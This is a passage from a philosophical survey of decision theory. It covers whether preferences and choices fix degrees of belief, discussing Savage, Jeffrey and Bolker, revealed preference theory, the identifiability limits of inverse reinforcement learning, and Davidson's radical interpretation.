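An observer could detect some other effects of grief. Suppose his wife's death would make Mr Smith more cautious, so that the utility of £x is x if she lives but only √x if she dies. He can bet that she dies, which he believes to degree 0.5, or he can bet both that she lives and that a ball drawn from a bag of five is the red one, which he believes to degree 0.1. For a prize of £100, the bet on her death has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet has 0.1 × 100 = 10. For a prize of £9,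 the figures are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The event he prefers to bet on depends on the prize, which violates Savage's fourth postulate, so the theorist knows not to trust the method. If her death instead halved the utility of every sum, his choices would not violate the postulate, and the theorist could not detect the problem this way.

Savage replied later the same month. He granted that the difficulty was serious, but was willing to consider consequences such as Mrs Smith dying on the operating table and yet being restored to her husband in good health. If Mr Smith can rank acts with such consequences, his preferences do show how much her survival affects the value of money. But this again requires him to rank impossible acts, and it is hard to believe that he has any definite preference between them.

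In an example adapted from Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane's of 1990, which Baccelli retells, a pound will buy one euro if the government survives a vote and two euros if it falls. Ana is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 if the government survives and a ticket that pays £1 if it falls. If a pound has the same utility for her either way, her degree of belief that the government will survive is 1/2. But the first ticket's prize is worth €1 and the second's is worth €2, so if a euro has the same utility for her either way, her degree of belief is 2/3. Both calculations keep utility constant across states, as Savage's convention requires, but they apply the convention to different currencies. So even a theorist who accepts the convention must decide which goods have constant utility.

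### Can further evidence restore a single answer?

One proposal is to ask Mr Smith what he would prefer if he knew that she had a one-half chance of living. Suppose he says he would then be indifferent between £50 if she lives and £100 if she dies. Since the two events would be equally likely, money must be worth half as much to him if she dies. If he is actually indifferent between £25 if she lives and £100 if she dies, then 25 × P(lives) = 50 × P(dies), and his degree of belief that she will live is 2/3. Ignoring the effect of his grief on the value of money would have given 4/5.

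*Do bets reveal beliefs?* discusses a theorem of this kind by Karni and the economist David Schmeidler. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) similarly uses hypothetical probabilities for cases that involve death or serious injury. Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. This is a serious problem for an economist who allows only choices as evidence, and less of one for a philosopher who thinks of preferences as mental rankings. But even the philosopher must assume that Mr Smith's tastes in the imagined case match his actual ones.

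The economist Jacques Drèze proposed a solution for agents who can influence the events they bet on. Suppose that Mr Smith will perform the operation himself, and that success has a probability of 0.8 if he works slowly and 0.5 if he works fast. A rival description multiplies his degree of belief in success by some number *a* and his degree of belief in failure by some number *b*, and adjusts his utilities to compensate. His degrees of belief must still add up to 1 in both cases, so

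0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 1 and 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 1.

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, so there is no rival description. Baccelli proves that the same reasoning works with more states if the agent's acts give rise to as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. (Linearly independent means that none of the sets is a weighted sum of the others.) He assumes that the agent loses no utility by influencing events, and that the effect of a state on utility doesn't depend on which act the agent chooses. The method can't show what Ana thinks about the weather, because she can't influence it.

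Baccelli shows that choices can also solve the problem for some agents without such influence, which many specialists had thought impossible. These agents, too, evaluate different acts with different probabilities. For example, a cautious agent may have a set of probabilities for rain and judge each act by whichever of them makes it look worst. The algebra then works as it did for Mr Smith, and under the same assumptions her choices can fix the whole set. However, the set may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs. For agents who maximise expected utility and can't influence events, Baccelli considers the problem unsolvable from choices alone. This is awkward because the classic theorems were meant to identify those agents' beliefs.

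New information, like influence, can fix an agent's beliefs. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, considers a retailer who chooses between a contract for a fixed quantity of goods and one that lets him set the quantity later. He believes demand will be high with probability 2/3 if consumer confidence turns out high and 1/3 if it turns out low. This again gives two equations for the two multipliers, and the only solution is that both equal 1. If news about consumer confidence did not affect his beliefs about demand, the two equations would be identical and his preferences would not fix his beliefs.

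The solution assumes that news changes the retailer's beliefs but not his utilities. Sadowski proves that this assumption doesn't restrict which contracts the retailer prefers, so those preferences can't be evidence for it. The same is true of Savage's convention, though this assumption is more plausible in many cases. Sadowski adds that one can use the beliefs found this way to predict the retailer's later orders, and those predictions could be wrong.

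Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that the probabilities are not unique and offer economic reasons for selecting one set. Those reasons don't show that the selected probabilities are the agent's beliefs, though they may be enough for economists.

### One ranking of everything

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had a different theory, which avoids impossible acts altogether. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he drops the distinction between states, acts and consequences. Ana ranks propositions, such as "it rains", "I take my umbrella" and "I get the job", according to how welcome it would be to learn that each is true. Jeffrey calls the corresponding number the proposition's *desirability*. It is an average over the ways in which the proposition could be true, each weighted by how likely it is:

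Des(A) = [P(A and B) × Des(A and B) + P(A and not B) × Des(A and not B)] / P(A).

A proposition that must be true, such as "I get the job or I don't", gives the agent no news, and by convention has a desirability of 0.

In 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory. The agent must be able to rank all propositions consistently, except those she is certain are false, and it must be possible to divide them ever more finely. The theorem depends mainly on two further conditions. The first is that if she prefers A to B and they can't both be true, "A or B" lies between them in her ranking. The second provides a test of equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, and C is less desirable and incompatible with both. If A is more probable than B, "A or C" is more desirable than "B or C", because A makes up more of the first mixture than B does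 of the second. If she is indifferent between the two mixtures, A and B are equally probable. The condition requires this test to give the same result for every suitable C.

The theorem shows that such a ranking fits some set of degrees of belief and desirabilities, but not that it fits only one. Suppose Ana has applied for a job that may be in Lisbon or in her home town:

| | First description: belief, desirability | Second description: belief, desirability |
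|---|---|---|
| She gets the job, in Lisbon | 0.1, 3 | 0.25, 1.2 |
| She gets the job | 0.4, 1.5 | 0.7, 0.857 |
| She gets the job, at home | 0.3, 1 | 0.45, 0.667 |
| She gets the job or she doesn't | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| She doesn't get the job | 0.6, −1 | 0.3, −2 |

The propositions have the same ranking under both descriptions, but under the first, Ana thinks she probably won't get the job. Under the second, she thinks she probably will, and a rejection would upset her more.

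To get from the first description to the second, choose a number *c*, here 0.5, and set

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + *c* × Des(A)) and Des′(A) = Des(A) / (1 + *c* × Des(A)).

For "she gets the job", this gives a new degree of belief of 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7 and a new desirability of 1.5 / 1.75 = 0.857. For "she doesn't", it gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and −1 / 0.5 = −2. The *product* of belief and desirability is the same under both descriptions, 0.6 for getting the job and −0.6 for not getting it. Each new degree of belief is the old one plus a fixed multiple of this product. The products add up for incompatible propositions just as probabilities do, so the new degrees of belief also obey the laws of probability. Bolker proved that, once a certainty has a desirability of 0, all the descriptions that fit a given ranking differ only by a transformation of this kind and by the choice of unit for desirability.

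The number *c* must keep 1 + *c* × Des(A) above zero for every proposition, or some degrees of belief would be zero or negative. If the best outcome for Ana is the job in Lisbon (3) and the worst is a rejection (−1), *c* must lie between −1/3 and 1. Her degree of belief that she will get the job could then be anything between 0.2 and 1.

Preferences fix which of two equally desirable propositions an agent thinks likelier, but they can leave the order open when the desirabilities differ, as with getting the job and not getting it. The transformation multiplies the degrees of belief in two equally desirable propositions by the same factor, so their order can't change. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson therefore go too far in claiming that the order of belief can be reversed for almost any pair of logically independent propositions, provided that belief times desirability isn't close to zero for either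 one. Their own example pairs "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career" with the same proposition about Copenhagen. If the agent doesn't care where it snows, these are equally desirable and their order can't be reversed.

### Three ways to fix Ana's chances

If Ana's desirabilities are unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how good or bad things could be for her, any *c* other than zero would give some proposition a negative degree of belief, so only one set of degrees of belief remains. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are like this, and find it even less plausible that people must have such preferences to have beliefs at all. Unbounded desirabilities also lead to problems such as the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize has a value of 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the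 third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, so the agent should give up any finite good for a chance to play. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this shows that unbounded preferences are irrational.

*A separate relation of confidence.* In 1999 Joyce proposed starting from two rankings, one of the agent's preferences and one of her confidence in different propositions. Even a little information about her confidence helps. If Ana is more confident that she won't get the job than that she will, *c* must be below 1/6. Now suppose she doesn't care where a wheel with ten equal slices stops, and she is exactly as confident of getting the job as she is that the wheel will stop on one of four particular slices. Propositions about the wheel have a desirability of 0, so the transformation does not change their probabilities. *c* must then be zero, and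 her degree of belief that she will get the job is 0.4.

The drawback is that the agent's preferences no longer determine her beliefs. According to *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Joyce's conditions on confidence are so strong that they fix the probabilities without any help from preferences. The draft proves a theorem with much weaker conditions on confidence, though it still treats confidence as distinct from preference. The theorist first uses the agent's preferences to construct a scale of utilities, as in Ramsey's method, and then uses this scale to find the probabilities.

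Whether this is a drawback depends on what belief is. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* quotes Jeffrey's claim that belief states that go with identical preference rankings "are in fact one and the same". If that is right, a second ranking adds nothing. Against this, Konek describes two people in a state of nirvana, who are indifferent between all prospects. It seems that one of them could still think rain more likely than the other does. Joyce's view allows this, though no preference would reveal the difference.

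In 1998 Richard Bradley proved that Jeffrey's theory yields unique degrees of belief if the agent also ranks "if … then" propositions. For example, the agent might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Conditionals can replace Ramsey's gambles because "if it rains, I go to Lisbon, and if not, I stay at home" leaves the weather open and attaches a result to each possibility. By contrast, "it rains and I go to Lisbon" specifies the weather, so Ana's ranking of it doesn't show how likely she thought rain was.

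The conditionals have to mean more than "it is not the case that dinner is chicken without white wine", because Jeffrey's theory already includes propositions of that sort and they would add no information. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that no choice could reveal the preferences that Bradley needs. A host can offer chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but the guest then chooses between two dinners, not between two conditionals. This is a good objection to inferring beliefs from choices, but it doesn't apply to someone who starts from preferences and is willing to ask about them.

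### Changing the rule

All of these rival descriptions use ordinary probabilities and have the agent favour whatever has the highest expected value. Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), drops both assumptions. He replaces each probability *p* with 9*p* + 1, so that certainty becomes 10 and impossibility becomes 1. In the original umbrella case, Ana's degrees of belief of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather become 6.4 and 4.6. Even on a scale where certainty is 10, these numbers break the laws of probability, because they add up to 11.

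The rule for choosing changes too. For each possible result, multiply its utility by the new degree of belief, subtract the utility once, and then add up the answers. With the original utilities of 5 for being encumbered, 0 for being wet and 10 for having free hands, this gives

- taking the umbrella: (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45
- leaving it: (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36.

The new totals are nine times the old expected utilities of 5 and 4. The same is true of every act, so Ana's preferences fit Zynda's description as well as they fit the usual one. Unless we already assume that she maximises expected utility, we can't infer from her preferences that her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

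Zynda suggests that we might choose the usual description because it is simpler or fits better with other things we know. Subtracting the utility each time does look like a pointless complication, but simplicity is not a reliable guide in general. The simplest description of Mr Smith's bets treats money as equally valuable to him whether or not his wife lives, and it gets his beliefs wrong.

### When do two descriptions say the same thing?

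Another reply is that Zynda's numbers are compatible with the usual ones, just as Fahrenheit readings are compatible with Celsius ones. H. Orri Stefánsson has defended a version of this reply. In his version, the psychologically real facts are comparisons, such as that Ana is more confident of rain than of dry weather, and the numbers are a conventional way of representing them. Zynda's transformation preserves all such comparisons.

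A few comparisons of likelihood may not be enough to settle what someone should do. Suppose again that being encumbered has a utility of 4, being wet 2 and being free-handed 8. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 8 − 6*p*, where *p* is the degree of belief in rain, and taking it has 4. Someone with *p* = 0.6 should leave the umbrella and someone with *p* = 0.7 should take it, although both think rain is more likely than not. A defender of the comparative view can add comparisons between rain and a spun wheel stopping on slices of different sizes, until they separate 0.6 from 0.7. But *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* argues that in some cases the agent's comparisons don't fix the ratios between probabilities, and that those ratios are still meaningful because of how confidence and utility together determine what she prefers.

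Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, defends the notational reply without reducing belief to comparisons. He compares degrees of belief with lengths. A two-metre plank laid end to end with a three-metre plank gives a length of five metres. We could instead represent a length of *m* metres by the number 2 to the power *m*. The planks would then have lengths of 4 and 8, and we would multiply these to get the total, 32, which is 2 to the power 5. We would have to rewrite any law of physics that involves length, but the rewritten law would describe the same facts.

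We can treat Ana's beliefs in the same way by replacing each probability *p* with 10 to the power *p*, raising each of these numbers to the power of the relevant utility, and multiplying the results. In the original case, taking the umbrella then comes to 10⁵ and leaving it comes to 10⁴, instead of 5 and 4. Elliott regards this description and Zynda's as different ways of writing the usual one. Alan Hájek had objected that Zynda's numbers are not probabilities, since they break the standard axioms. Elliott agrees, but points out that beliefs are not numbers in the first place. The fact that probabilities can represent Ana's beliefs doesn't mean that nothing else can.

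If all descriptions that fit the same preferences counted as the same description in different notation, those in the state-dependent cases would do so too. Elliott therefore requires one rule that translates every old degree of belief into a new one and another that translates every old utility, and neither rule may depend on the other quantity. The translated theory must also assign the same preferences to every possible agent. Zynda's description meets these requirements, because a degree of belief of 0.6, for example, always becomes 6.4, and the utilities don't change.

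No rule based only on the old utilities can produce the state-dependent description of Ana, because a utility of 4 became 2.5 in the rain and 10 on a dry day. The two descriptions therefore attribute different states of mind to her. The alternatives in Jeffrey's theory also seem to attribute different states of mind, since the new degree of belief in a proposition depends on its desirability as well as on the old degree of belief.

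Elliott also applies the test to attitudes to risk. Suppose Ana's degrees of belief are 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in dry weather, the squares of the usual 0.6 and 0.4, and she takes their square roots before using them to weigh her options. She will choose exactly as before. On the most natural reading, she has different beliefs and a special attitude to risk, and their effects on her choices happen to cancel out, so she differs psychologically from the Ana who believes to degrees 0.6 and 0.4.

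Elliott can treat these as real differences because he takes degrees of belief to be psychological quantities that exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. Anyone who thinks beliefs consist in preferences has no such quantity to appeal to, so they must either accept that "0.5" and "0.8" describe the same state of mind or find some further fact about Ana that favours one number over the other.

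## Does behaviour reveal preferences?

Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey all start from an agent's preferences, but Ana's neighbour can see only what she does. Economists often infer preferences directly from choices, so if Ana takes her umbrella when she could have left it at home, they conclude that she prefers taking it. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced this approach in 1938, and it became *revealed preference* theory. He required only that a consumer's purchases be consistent. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the second on a day when she could afford the first.

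Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give a similar condition for choices from menus. Suppose Ana picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice. If the juice runs out, she must still pick tea. If her choices from all possible menus meet this condition, there is a ranking such that she always picks the highest-ranked item on offer. Rubinstein and Salant call this ranking her behavioural preferences. Economists usually assume that it is also her mental ranking, but the condition does not establish this. In one extreme example, someone has clear desires but, through some fault in how he makes decisions, always picks what he wants least. His choices meet the condition, but the ranking that fits them is the reverse of his mental ranking.

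*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005; final version 2008) defends relying on choices alone. Its main argument, quoted in the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), concerns new economic theories based on brain scans or psychological tests. If such a theory predicts new choices, economists can test it by observing choices. If it doesn't, its change to the old theory is empty.

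This is persuasive if economists only want to predict choices, but they also want to say what would make people better off. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which saying this depends on a preference that the players' choices can't reveal. Suppose Ana and a friend must each go to the park or the museum, and can't phone each other. Both would most like to meet in the park, then to meet in the museum, and would least like to miss each other. Ana's choices can show that she wants to go wherever her friend is, but not that she prefers meeting in the park to meeting in the museum, because she doesn't control where her friend goes. An economist who says that they would be better off meeting in the park is relying on that second preference. In a 2009 reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, Schipper likewise argues that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could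 reveal.

### Which options did she have?

When Ana mistook an umbrella for a walking stick, her movement alone didn't show what she had chosen. The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the general argument against revealed preference theory that nobody can infer an agent's preferences without assuming something about what she believes her options are. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, an employer receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and chooses candidate A. An observer concludes that the employer prefers A to B, but the employer hasn't read the files and just likes whichever one is on top of the pile.

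Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts this about the options, but argues that economists can keep their behavioural reading of preference and their usual methods. In a reply to Hausman, Thoma (2023) adds that economists can describe the options as finely as suits the behaviour they are studying. They might find out which features of a basket of goods make people more likely to buy it, and then ask which mental states best explain the pattern. Thoma thinks treating preferences as mental from the start prejudges this question. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that the recent philosophical defences of the theory, including Thoma's, all fail.

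A choice may also reveal less than a preference. Ana has two identical umbrellas and takes the one on the left. This shows that she didn't prefer the other, but she may well have been indifferent. Savage suggested adding a small bonus to the option the agent didn't take. If a penny makes Ana switch, she was at least close to indifferent. But this assumes that she wants the penny, which is itself a preference. The test also fails when someone can't compare the options. A student torn between law and music will probably still be torn if the law firm offers another pound a year.

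Rubinstein and Salant suggest that economists should also record the order in which options appear. If Ana takes the umbrella on the first hook, even after someone swaps the umbrellas, she is probably indifferent between them. But she might care about the hook, as the employer cared about the top of the pile.

### Making any choices consistent

Sen's polite dinner guest, who took the medium apple from three but the small one from two, violates the condition on menus. We can remove the inconsistency by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Taking a medium apple and leaving a larger one" is polite, while "taking the largest apple on the plate" is rude, so the guest had different options on the two occasions.

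But if the description of every outcome includes the menu it came from, no outcome ever appears on two menus, so no choices can violate the consistency condition. Even a guest who picked apples at random would count as consistent. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or the social rules she follows.

The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular unless "staying at home" and "staying at home after turning down the mountains" are different outcomes. Broome treats two outcomes as different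 only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This stops people from excusing every inconsistency, but it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about. Two observers who disagree about whether cowardice matters will infer different preferences from the same behaviour.

We can also explain inconsistent choices by keeping the descriptions and changing our assumption about how the person chooses. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who chooses a hotel by first crossing out every hotel that is both worse and more expensive than another on the list, and then picking her favourite of the rest. Suppose Ana picks hotel C from a list of A and C. When hotel B, which has more stars than C and costs less, is added to the list, she crosses out C and picks A. No single ranking fits both choices, but an observer who knows her procedure can work out which hotels she crosses out and which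 of the rest she prefers.

The observer can also test whether she follows this procedure. If she does, she will never choose C from any list that includes B, because adding B made her abandon C for something other than B. The hypothesis is therefore more than an excuse for her earlier choices, though the observer had to think of it first.

### Menus that would change her mind

If Ana always picks her favourite option, the neighbour never sees how she ranks the others. The classic theorems require a complete ranking, so economists ask what she *would* choose if only two of the options were available. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) argues that even a correct answer need not show her present preferences. Hausman made a similar argument earlier, which Elliott thinks other philosophers have neglected.

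Suppose Ana has a hundred options this evening, and going out for Thai food is her favourite. Near the bottom, she ranks dancing like a chicken just above singing a power ballad in the street. Now imagine that dancing and singing are the only things she can do. If her beliefs stayed the same, she would try to go to the restaurant. She would choose between dancing and singing only if she had discovered that she couldn't do anything else, and this discovery would change many of her other beliefs. She might suspect that someone had drugged her, and sing because she thought it more likely to bring help. We would then learn what Ana prefers when she is frightened, which might be the opposite of what she actually prefers now.

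Elliott makes the point more precise by distinguishing two things Ana might learn. She might learn that she will either dance or sing, although she could have done something else. Updating on this doesn't change how she ranks the two. Or she might learn that dancing and singing are her only options, which is a much stranger thing to learn. This is what she learns when her menu of options changes.

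The argument is weak when the change is small. If a restaurant runs out of fish, its customers don't rethink how the world works, so a waiter can learn a lot from what they order instead. But a complete ranking requires drastic changes too. Removing options one at a time doesn't help, because by the ninety-eighth removal Ana will have noticed that something is very wrong. Elliott also argues that observers can't recover the ranking from what she would do if her *evidence* had been different, the kind of fact Lewis relied on.

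None of this affects the theorems, which are about what follows from preferences. The neighbour could still ask Ana how she ranks dancing and singing, but he would have to understand her language.

### Rewards instead of preferences

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to learn people's goals by watching what they do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes someone's actions and looks for a *reward function* that would explain them. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the algorithm assumes that the person tries to earn a high total over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with an older method in economics that uses much the same mathematics. In the largest application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer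 how travellers weigh factors such as distance, traffic and scenery, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, observed that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If every action earns Ana nothing, then no other action could earn her more than the one she takes. This is the problem of indifference again, on a larger scale. Early algorithms excluded the zero reward only because researchers designed them to look for the reward function that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

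Most later algorithms assume that people make mistakes, but make serious ones less often than minor ones. They take the probability of an action to be proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, if every reward were zero, Ana would choose at random, so regular behaviour is evidence against zero reward. But other trivial reward functions still fit. Suppose she walks to work by the left-hand path on 80 per cent of days and by the right-hand path on the rest. We can set the reward for each action to the natural logarithm of its probability, about −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward function built this way fits any behaviour perfectly. However, it doesn't explain why Ana likes the left-hand path.

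There are less trivial rivals too. Suppose the left-hand path takes her to a café, from which she walks on to the office, while the right-hand path goes straight there:

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left-hand path | 2 | 12 |
| Walk on from the café | 4 | −6 |
| Take the right-hand path | 5 | 5 |

On both accounts, the route past the café is worth 6 in total and the direct route 5, so both predict the same behaviour. On the first, Ana mildly enjoys both parts of the longer walk. On the second, she loves the left-hand path and hates leaving the café. To get the second function, we added 10 to the action that takes her to the café and subtracted 10 from the action by which she leaves. In general, if *r* is the reward for an action and *h* is any function that gives a number to each situation, then

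new reward = *r* + β × (average *h* of the situations that may come next) − *h* of the present situation

fits the same behaviour, where β is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. (In the café example, β is 1.) Ng and colleagues called this *potential shaping* in 1999.

The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the café closes and the left-hand path now leads directly to the office. The first function gives 2 for the left-hand path and 5 for the right, so Ana should switch to the right-hand path. The second gives 12 and 5, so she should keep going left. An algorithm that predicted her behaviour perfectly before the change could therefore be wrong afterwards.

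### How much can an algorithm recover?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what unlimited data of different kinds would reveal about an agent's rewards. Someone who always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best in each situation, which is consistent with a very wide range of rewards. Someone who makes mistakes in the assumed way reveals more, because how often she makes a mistake shows how much reward she loses by it, but two kinds of ambiguity about her rewards remain.

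One is potential shaping, and the other arises when the reward depends on how an action turns out. If a picnic is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, rewards of 10 for sun and 0 for rain have the same average as 0 for sun and 10 for rain, so Ana will go on as many picnics either way. In a sunnier place, the two sets of rewards would lead to different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the chances of different results have changed, the average rewards an algorithm learned in the old setting could take any value in the new one.

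People's comparisons can reveal much more than their actions. Suppose someone repeatedly watches pairs of short clips and says which shows the better behaviour. If she makes fewer mistakes as the difference between the clips grows, and does so at the rate the model assumes, then choosing the better clip 73 per cent of the time means its reward is one unit higher, and 88 per cent means two units. With enough comparisons, an algorithm can find the reward for everything that could happen. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal less, because her answers would give only the order of the clips. The result depends on the assumption about mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely behave exactly as such models assume.

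They also point out that an algorithm often doesn't need the true reward function, because most of the ambiguities are harmless if the aim is only to find the best actions in the same setting. An app that recommends Ana's route can use either of the café functions until the café closes, but someone who wants to know what she cares about has to choose between them.

Rawat and Rust show how much one must assume to get a unique answer. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, 20 numbers describe everything the agent does, but by their count it takes 321 to describe her rewards, beliefs and patience. Economists therefore often assume that her beliefs match the real probabilities, that she has a particular level of patience, and that one action in each situation has a particular reward. They can then work out the other rewards from her behaviour. But if the rewards they assumed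 are wrong, the model will still fit her behaviour perfectly while getting her rewards wrong.

Researchers can also assume an agent's rewards and infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that winning a game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0. They then used where the servers aimed, along with some further assumptions about the form of the servers' beliefs, to infer how the servers thought each direction affected their chances of winning. Tennis suits this method because there is little doubt about what the players want.

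Watching the same person in different settings can also help. If Ana takes the right-hand path after the café closes, we can reject the second reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two settings are enough to determine the rewards, up to an added constant, if the effects of actions differ enough between them.

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that behaviour in a single setting isn't enough to identify an agent's rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour depends only on *differences* in value between the actions available in a situation, so raising all the values equally has no effect. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states as a theorem that behaviour fixes rewards only up to potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit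 from finite sets of situations and actions to much more general ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit the behaviour, and selects among them by favouring simple structure.

### Trying to get wet and failing

All these results assume that we know how the agent gets from rewards to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their *planner* is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

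They prove that *any* reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner. The proof is very short: take a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Three pairs fit everything Ana does:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
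| Ignores rewards and produces a fixed pattern of behaviour | 0 for everything |

The same trick works on a sensible account of Ana, in which she wants to stay dry and is fairly good at getting what she wants. We can reverse both parts and say that she wants to get wet but is systematically bad at getting what she wants. Watching her in other places won't tell us which account is right, because someone who always does the opposite of what would satisfy her will do so everywhere.

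Choosing the simplest explanation of Ana's behaviour won't reliably identify her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Any program that describes Ana's true pair can also produce her behaviour, with a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So the shortest description of her behaviour is at most slightly longer than the shortest description of the true pair. Each trivial pair in the table needs only a description of her behaviour and a few more instructions, so these pairs are always among the simplest that fit. Reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether Ana wants to be wet or dry.

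This depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in any ordinary one. They also conjecture that the true pair is usually more complex than the trivial ones. For example, a description of it would have to include how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. They don't prove this, but the case against simplicity requires only that the bad explanations be about as simple as the good one.

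If we applied the reversed pair to everyone, calling what people seek "negative reward" and saying that they all minimise reward, we would only be changing the notation, by the test that Elliott proposed for Zynda's numbers. But it would be a real mistake to reverse Ana's wants while still using "reward" to mean what is good for her. A machine that did this and then tried to help her would work to get her wet. Armstrong and Mindermann show that caution can't remove this sort of risk, because whatever a machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

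Stuart Russell has questioned whether the theorem matters in practice, since it would be ridiculous to suppose that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. But we know he was trying to win because we know about championships and prize money, and his moves alone might not be enough to show it. A parent playing chess with a small child may well try to lose, and sometimes wins by mistake.

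Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people often judge each other's aims correctly. They infer that people share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. A researcher can build some of these into an algorithm. For example, Owain Evans and colleagues assumed that people may be short-sighted in particular ways, and inferred people's biases and preferences from their behaviour. This works when the list of possible biases is roughly right, but nobody has a complete list.

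Language models could supply many more such assumptions, since they learn from enormous numbers of descriptions of what people did and why. Even GPT-3, an early model, answered that Kasparov wanted to beat Deep Blue but would probably care more about encouraging his young daughter if he were playing her. This may solve much of the practical problem without contradicting the theorem, because the model's assumptions come from what people have written about one another and not from the behaviour it is interpreting. The model also starts from a description such as "he played a game of chess with his daughter", so someone has already interpreted the movements as particular actions.

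## How did Davidson propose to work out beliefs, desires and meanings together?

Ana's neighbour could learn a lot about her preferences by asking her, but only if they share a language. Suppose they don't, and Ana looks out of the window and says something with obvious conviction. The neighbour knows neither what she believes nor what her sentence means. If he knew that she believed it was raining, he could guess that the sentence means that it is raining, and if he knew what the sentence meant, he could infer what she believes.

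Davidson called understanding someone from this starting point *radical interpretation*. He adapted the idea from Quine, who had asked how a linguist could translate a wholly unknown language by observing which sentences its speakers accept. In papers from 1973 and 1974, Davidson started with the sentences that a speaker *holds true*, since an observer may be able to tell that Ana holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, say that he escaped the circle by holding one factor steady. Here, the neighbour assumes that Ana's beliefs about her surroundings are mostly correct. If she holds a sentence true when it is raining nearby and not otherwise, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

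Davidson later added desire as a third unknown. His reasons went back to experiments he had helped to run in the 1950s.

### The Stanford experiments

In 1954 Davidson, the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the philosopher Patrick Suppes tried out a version of Ramsey's method with real money, and in 1957 they published a book on it, *Decision Making*. Their 1955 report, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, explains what they wanted to improve. Some experimenters had assumed that people's degrees of belief match the actual odds, and used this to calculate utilities. Others had assumed that every extra cent has the same utility, and used this to calculate degrees of belief. Davidson and his colleagues saw no more reason to accept one assumption than the other, so they set out to measure both utilities and degrees of belief.

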